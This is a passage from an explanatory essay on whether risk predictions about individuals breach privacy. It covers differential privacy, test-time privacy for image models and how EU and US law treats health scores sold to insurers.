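Lu and Sridharan's measure, called predictability, counts some of the general knowledge that differential privacy ignores. Like Dalenius's aim, it compares what an attacker can infer before and after a release. For a stolen set of records C and a sensitive question q, the gain is

(error of the best guess from C alone) − (error of the best guess from C and the release),

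averaged over the people whose records the attacker lacks. The measure takes the most revealing question for each theft, averages over possible thefts and over the release's noise, and then takes the worst dataset.

Suppose 15,000 of the hospital's 50,000 patients smoke. A thief steals 10,000 records from one server, and only 200 of those patients are smokers. The hospital then publishes the overall smoking rate of 30% at ε = 1, with so little noise that the figure is practically exact. The thief can work out that 14,800 of the other 40,000 patients smoke, or 37%. If the thief had expected the stolen records to be typical, the estimated chance that each remaining patient smokes rises from 2% to 37%, and the mean squared error of the thief's guesses falls by about 0.12. If the stolen records had been a random sample, about 30% of the patients in the sample would have smoked, and the error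 would have fallen by about 0.00003.

Lu and Sridharan prove that this gain can stay large even when ε shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. In the extreme case where the attacker has every record but one and every yes-or-no question is sensitive, low predictability implies a form of differential privacy based on average information.

Critics of the causal position can use this to measure inferences about a group without treating all general knowledge as a leak. A link between smoking and cancer adds little if the attacker could already find it in the stolen records. The problem of Dwork and Naor's coded hints doesn't arise either, because the designer specifies in advance what the attacker knows. But the measure covers only people in the dataset, so a low value wouldn't guarantee any protection for Ben, who isn't in it.

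### From a general pattern to a named person's score

The smoking-and-cancer defence is about publishing a general pattern, but the hospital also calculates a score for a named person and sends it to an insurer. The causal test gives a different answer if we apply it to Ben's form instead of the training data, because his score changes with his details.

Bun and colleagues cite this kind of change as evidence that a prediction isn't about the individual. That description fits the general rule well, since the rule stays the same whoever uses it, but it fits the score poorly because the score depends on Ben's own details. Their point about moving house doesn't apply to the score either, because the insurer can store it under Ben's name and keep it when he moves.

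The defence still has some force when the insurer already holds all the details used for the score. If the hospital had published its model, the insurer could have calculated Ben's score itself, along with everybody else's. Selling one score therefore reveals less than publishing the model would. The main difference is that a hospital selling scores can refuse to score Ben, ask for his consent or restrict what the insurer does with the result, but it gives up these choices once the model is public.

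The defence fails when the score depends on details that the insurer lacks, such as Ben's answers to a questionnaire on the hospital's website. If the hospital fills in Ana's details from her patient record, the inference is a breach even by Kifer and colleagues' test, because the hospital used her record to make it.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff goes further with the idea of predictive privacy, which he introduced in 2021. On his account, someone violates a person's predictive privacy by using data about many other people to predict sensitive information about that person, without their knowledge or against their will, if the prediction could lead to decisions that affect their wellbeing or freedom. He uses the term "prediction gap" for the step from statistical knowledge about a group to a prediction about one person. The people whose data make the prediction possible may have shared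 their data willingly and even anonymously, but their consent doesn't protect the person the prediction is about.

This answers the charge that critics would have to outlaw science. The study of smoking and cancer makes no prediction about Ben, and a doctor who assesses his risk at his request has his agreement. An insurer that secretly scores him predicts his risk without his agreement, which violates his privacy on Mühlhoff's account. Someone who shares McSherry's view can reply that this is unfair treatment and that calling it a privacy violation confuses two problems. They may be right about the word, but the reply doesn't address Ben's complaint. Mühlhoff's account also has a difficult consequence, since an insurer that charges smokers more against their wishes seems to violate their privacy even if it uses only published statistics. Preventing that would require rules about how insurers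 use predictions, because adding noise in training doesn't restrict their use.

### Acting on a prediction from a corrupted photograph

*Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes an insurer that collects photographs from public forums. Someone posts a picture of a harmless birthmark, and an upload error distorts the image. The insurer runs a freely available medical model on it, gets a confident diagnosis of melanoma, a serious skin cancer, and unfairly refuses to cover the person. Ashiq and colleagues use the term "test-time privacy" for protection against this kind of harm. They understand privacy here as freedom from unfair interference, which doesn't depend on keeping information secret.

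Existing methods don't prevent this harm. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about its training data but doesn't stop it from making a confident diagnosis. If the photograph was in the training data, the developer could remove it and retrain, but the new model would usually make the same diagnosis. Filtering the model's outputs doesn't work either, because anyone who has downloaded the model can remove the filter.

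Ashiq and colleagues recognise that many privacy researchers would say the model is working as expected and the loss of privacy happened when the photograph became public. They reply that companies routinely use public data that may be outdated, corrupted or confidential. They also compare the insurer to someone who has read a confidential document and knows they mustn't act on it.

The example shows that a prediction can cause serious harm even if it is false and reveals no secret. It therefore supports checking the data and asking a doctor more than it supports a new kind of privacy. A correct diagnosis from a clear photograph would test the causal position better, because the insurer would learn something true that the person might have wanted to keep private.

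The proposed remedy makes the model deliberately uncertain about chosen images. The developer first makes a list of images to protect. It then continues training the model with two aims: to give every possible answer equal probability for the protected images, and to classify all other images correctly. With a weight θ between 0 and 1, training minimises

θ · (departure from equal probabilities on protected images) + (1 − θ) · (classification error on other images).

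If there are two possible diagnoses, the model should give each a 50% probability for the birthmark, so the insurer can only guess. A higher θ makes the model's predictions on the protected images more uncertain but may reduce its accuracy on the others. Ashiq and colleagues prove that if training finds the true minimum, the developer can't do better on one aim without doing worse on the other.

A second version adds noise and comes with an (ε, δ) certificate that outsiders can check. This ε has a different meaning from the hospital's. It measures how closely the result resembles a model that solves the two-part problem exactly, and doesn't limit what anyone can infer about a person.

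In tests on several standard image collections, the method made the models at least three times as uncertain about protected images, with only small losses of accuracy on the rest. The protection applies only to the model the developer changes, so the insurer can use another model or an older copy. The developer also needs to know which images to protect, and can't know to protect those of a stranger like Ben until he asks. The insurer may also infer from an evenly split answer that an image is on the protected list. Ashiq and colleagues don't count this as a violation, but the insurer could still treat the missing diagnosis as a reason to refuse cover.

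## How the law treats predictions passed to third parties

Privacy law raises two separate questions about the hospital's product: whether the trained model still counts as personal data about Ana and the other contributors, and whether Ben's score is personal data about Ben. Differential privacy is useful evidence on the first question but hardly bears on the second, because ε does not limit what can be inferred about Ben. The dispute over whether an accurate inference violates anyone's privacy mostly does not matter under the laws below, because they cover information about an identifiable person whether it was collected or inferred.

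### Whether the model is still about its contributors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators have to decide case by case.

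A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract a contributor's personal data directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, through queries. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so they may ask for more proof about a model that anybody can download than about one that only employees can access.

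The board names differential privacy as an example of the techniques regulators should look for, but no technique is decisive, and the board gives no value of ε. At ε = 1, the hospital has a reasonable case. At ε = 10, a slight suspicion about Ana could grow to near certainty, so the guarantee alone proves almost nothing and the hospital would have to rely on tests. The board points out that a model that withstands the known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks. A small ε also protects against unknown attacks, so it is better evidence than a clean test report.

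The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject". An ε that covers one hospital admission doesn't establish this for a patient with 20 admissions, and neither does a measure that averages over patients. The board also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model. This is a problem for private prediction, because the unprotected models behind the noisy answers may well be personal data even if the answers reveal very little.

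The board wants evidence that no output "relates" to the people in the training data, but it doesn't say whether to read this literally. If the insurer submits Ana's details, the score is about Ana, and she is a contributor. Under a literal reading, no accurate health model could pass, whatever its ε. The sensible reading is that the output mustn't reveal anything about Ana that the model learned from her own record, which is close to the causal test that defenders of differential privacy use.

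The board considers that if the hospital trained the model unlawfully but made it anonymous before putting it to use, the unlawful training shouldn't affect the model's later operation. The GDPR still applies to any personal data the hospital collects while using the model, such as Ben's form.

### Whether the score is about Ben

A score with Ben's name on it relates to an identified person, so it is personal data even if it is wrong. The EDPB describes statistically inferred information as personal data that may be accurate or inaccurate. Under the GDPR, the hospital is also "profiling" Ben, because the term includes using personal data to predict someone's health.

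Health data belong to the special categories, which organisations may process only under a short list of exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. The GDPR's preamble lists "disease risk" as health information, so the hospital's score clearly counts as health data. It is less clear whether a "lifestyle index" would count if it never mentions illness but lets the insurer work out that Ben is probably diabetic.

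In *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. An ethics commission put the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal such a fact only through "comparison or deduction", as the law firm Wiggin puts it. Another firm, Van Bael & Bellis, concludes in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that deleting the sensitive columns from a database may not be enough, since an organisation must also check whether its system uses proxies for them.

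The deduction from a partner's name was nearly certain, whereas Ben's score is a probability. Two later rulings make that difference less important. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court said that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In Lindenapotheke (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data about the customer, even though the medicine may be for somebody else. Some statistical hints are presumably too weak to count, or every postcode would be health data, but the Court hasn't said where the threshold is.

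### When the recipient relies on the score

Suppose the insurer refuses to insure Ben because of his score, and he asks why. The insurer doesn't know how the hospital calculated the score. The hospital replies that it only supplied a number and the insurer made the decision.

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, made roughly this argument in case C-634/21, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in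 almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, applicants would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank lacked the information and SCHUFA would have had no duty to provide it.

A second case, C-203/22, concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Telling the person how different details would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

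If the insurer turns down nearly everyone with a score above 0.7, the hospital is making automated decisions about the insurer's applicants under Article 22 of the GDPR. Because the decisions use health data, the hospital needs either the applicants' explicit consent or a specific law in the public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. If an underwriter really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 probably doesn't apply to the hospital, though the rest of the GDPR does.

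### Coded scores and the proposed new definition

The hospital might replace names with codes and keep the key. The Court of Justice of the EU explained in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that whether such coded data is still personal data can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them that Deloitte might receive them.

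The Court rejected the view that coded data are personal data for everybody just because a key exists somewhere. Under the full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the comments are non-personal in Deloitte's hands only if Deloitte can neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking with other data. A risk of identification doesn't count if it is insignificant in practice, for example because identification is illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

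Codes don't protect Ben, because the insurer sent in his form and knows which code came back. They could matter if the hospital sent a table of coded scores to a research firm. If the table included postcode, birth date and sex, the firm could identify many people just as Sweeney identified the governor. If it contained only scores and broad age groups, it might not be personal data for the firm. It would become personal data again if the firm passed it to an insurer that could match it to names. The agency had a duty to inform people about recipients from the moment it collected the data, regardless of what Deloitte could later do with the data, and the hospital would have the same duty.

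In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a looser version of this rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that a definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

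The member states' position also keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU announced this position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. The member states prefer to deal with coded data separately. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes a September draft under which coded data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. A Council of the EU working paper proposes a new Article 29a that would move part of the preamble's test into the law itself and have the EDPB specify when coding is good enough.

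Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. The three institutions can negotiate only after that, so in early December 2026 the old definition is still the law. None of these versions of the definition would help a hospital that sells scores on named people, because its customer can identify them all.

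### Inferences and automated decisions in California

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest. Its definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences drawn from other personal information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, predispositions or behaviour, among other things.

In March 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, including those the business generated itself, though the business may keep its algorithm secret. The right to deletion covers only information the business collected from the person, so Ben could see his score and still be unable to have it erased.

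In California, the question is whether the model is "deidentified" information, meaning that nobody can reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and bind its recipients by contract. The word "infer" is a problem here, as it is in the EU, because a risk model is meant to infer things about particular people. A small ε can't show that nobody will use the model to infer things about Ana.

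California's new rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must tell people before using such a system on them, explain its logic on request and in many cases let them opt out. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision, such as one about a loan, housing, a job or health care. An earlier draft also listed insurance, but the final text doesn't. An insurer can therefore refuse Ben on the basis of a score without triggering these particular rules.

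The Act also exempts non-profit organisations, most medical records that federal law already protects, and much of what credit bureaus do. It would matter less to the hospital than to a data company that calculated the same score from shopping records.

### Federal law and misleading promises

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 fits the sale of scores well. Under the Act, a company that regularly evaluates information on consumers and sells it for credit or insurance decisions is a consumer reporting agency, and what it sells is a consumer report. The agency may not supply a report containing medical information for an insurance decision unless the person agrees. An insurer that refuses someone because of a report must tell them so and name the agency, and the person can then dispute mistakes in the report.

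In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the Act to Milliman and Ingenix, which sold insurers reports based on applicants' prescription histories. It alleged that the companies had failed to tell insurers about these duties. A hospital that sells illness scores to insurers is in a similar business, and using a differentially private model to produce the scores would not be a defence.

The FTC can also act against deceptive claims about privacy. In 2023 it took action against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had promised to keep health information private but had uploaded its users' email addresses to Facebook for advertising. BetterHelp hashed the addresses first, but Facebook could still match them to accounts. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. In 2024 Avast, a maker of antivirus software, agreed to pay $16.5 million. It had told users that it would share their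 data only in anonymous and aggregate form, but a subsidiary sold detailed browsing records that buyers could link to individuals.

Neither case involved differential privacy, but the same reasoning could apply to the hospital. Suppose it tells applicants, "We use differential privacy, so your health information stays private." The hospital does use differential privacy, but Ben's health information doesn't stay private, because his predicted illness risk goes to an insurer. Saying that patients are protected at ε = 1 would also be misleading if the guarantee covered only single admissions. The hospital could accurately tell Ben that differential privacy protects the patients whose data trained the model, and that the insurer will see his score.

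### A right to reasonable inferences

These laws let Ben see his score and sometimes demand an explanation, but they give him little power to object to the inference being drawn at all. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), proposes such a power and argues that European law gives inferences less protection than other personal data. In 2014, for instance, the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file wasn't personal data about the applicant, though the facts in it were.

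Their right would apply to high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to justify:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

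A person could later challenge an inference as unreasonable. If Ben did, the hospital would have to justify using his prescriptions, and perhaps his postcode, as well as showing that the scores predict illness well.

Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions about people, so that someone can have a wrong opinion corrected. If they are right, part of the third requirement is already law, and it adds less than it seems to. But the accuracy principle doesn't address whether an inference is acceptable, which is the part Ben needs if his score is correct.

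The second requirement, acceptability, is also the hardest to apply, because insurers, patients and regulators disagree about which facts are a fair basis for a premium. Wachter and Mittelstadt also acknowledge that their proposal conflicts with trade secrets and other business interests. Statistical reliability is a property of a method across many people. If the hospital gives 100 applicants a score of 0.7 and 70 of them fall ill, the method is reliable, but Ben may still be one of the other 30, and he can't show that by challenging the method. The proposal would be most useful against bad data and irrelevant proxies. A challenge to an accurate score based on relevant medical details would depend on the vague second requirement.

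### Three ways to make the sale

Suppose the insurer is in the EU and sends in Ben's form with his signed agreement. He must explicitly consent to a health prediction, and a general clause about "processing your application" isn't enough. The insurer has to tell him that the hospital receives his form, and either the insurer or the hospital has to be able to explain the score. In the United States he must also agree to the report, and he gets a notice if the insurer turns him down. US health insurers generally can't refuse individual applicants or charge them more because of their health, so a US version of the example would concern life or disability insurance.

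If the insurer sends only Ana's name and the hospital fills in the rest from her record, the legal position is much worse, because she gave those details for treatment. In the EU, the hospital would need a legal basis for this new use, and medical confidentiality would usually be an obstacle too. Under US health privacy rules, it would need her written authorisation, which must state that the hospital is being paid. Private training makes no difference in either place, because the score draws directly on her record.

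The hospital could also sell the model itself. If a regulator accepts that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to that sale, and the insurer becomes responsible for each score it calculates. So the hospital may have fewer duties when it sells a model that can score anybody than when it sells one score. This follows from the GDPR's focus on information about identifiable people, but it is strange if the aim is to limit what insurers infer. Ben keeps his rights against the insurer, which can't claim ignorance of the method now that it has the model.

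### What contracts and access controls can add

Where differential privacy doesn't protect Ben, the hospital can attach conditions to the use of his score. How well those conditions protect him depends on whether the hospital can enforce them before it releases the score or has to trust the insurer to follow them afterwards.

| Condition | Who carries it out | How a dishonest insurer gets round it |
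|---|---|---|
| No score until Ben confirms his consent to the hospital | Hospital | Pressing Ben to agree |
| Only "high" or "low", never the exact score | Hospital | Changing his form slightly and asking again |
| One request per application | Hospital | Inventing applications or opening more accounts |
| Use for this application only | Insurer | Copying the score into another system |
| No resale | Insurer | Selling it quietly |
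| Deletion after the decision | Insurer | Keeping a backup |

The first three conditions offer some protection even if the insurer is untrustworthy, though imperfectly. The most valuable is having the hospital contact Ben directly, since it prevents secret scoring. The last three are promises, so they depend on the insurer keeping them. Nissim and colleagues note that contracts for research data often strictly limit how a recipient may use or pass on the data, but they also describe why remedies after a leak tend to fail. In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by 650,000 users without their names. The New York Times soon identified one of the users and AOL withdrew the file, but copies remained online.

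Written assurances have failed too. In 2015 Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and it demanded that both delete the data. Both certified that they had, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. According to the FTC, some of Avast's contracts didn't forbid buyers to re-identify people, and others forbade it in wording that still let buyers connect the browsing records with individual users.

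The hospital is more likely to catch a buyer that breaks the contract if it logs every request, reserves a right to inspect the insurer's systems, and rounds the scores slightly differently for each buyer, so that a leaked batch can be traced to its source. These measures deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but they do little against one that plans to disappear. A fine paid to the hospital also doesn't compensate Ben, who isn't a party to the contract.

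The hospital could go further by keeping the score inside its own system, so that the insurer supplies its pricing rule and gets back only a premium. But if the rule charges €40 a month for scores below 0.7 and €90 for scores above it, the insurer can tell from the premium which side of 0.7 Ben's score is on. Only the exact score and the details behind it stay hidden.

Legislation can bind people a contract can't, such as a broker who buys the score from the insurer. It can also forbid a use of the information no matter who has it. The EU's regulation on a European Health Data Space lets researchers and companies apply for access to health records, but prohibits them from using the data to exclude people from insurance or raise their premiums. Most of its rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029. Under a ban like this, a recipient would still know that Ben is probably diabetic, and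 a dishonest one might act on it. But a regulator can examine records of premiums and refusals across thousands of customers, whereas a copied score may leave no trace outside the insurer's own computers.
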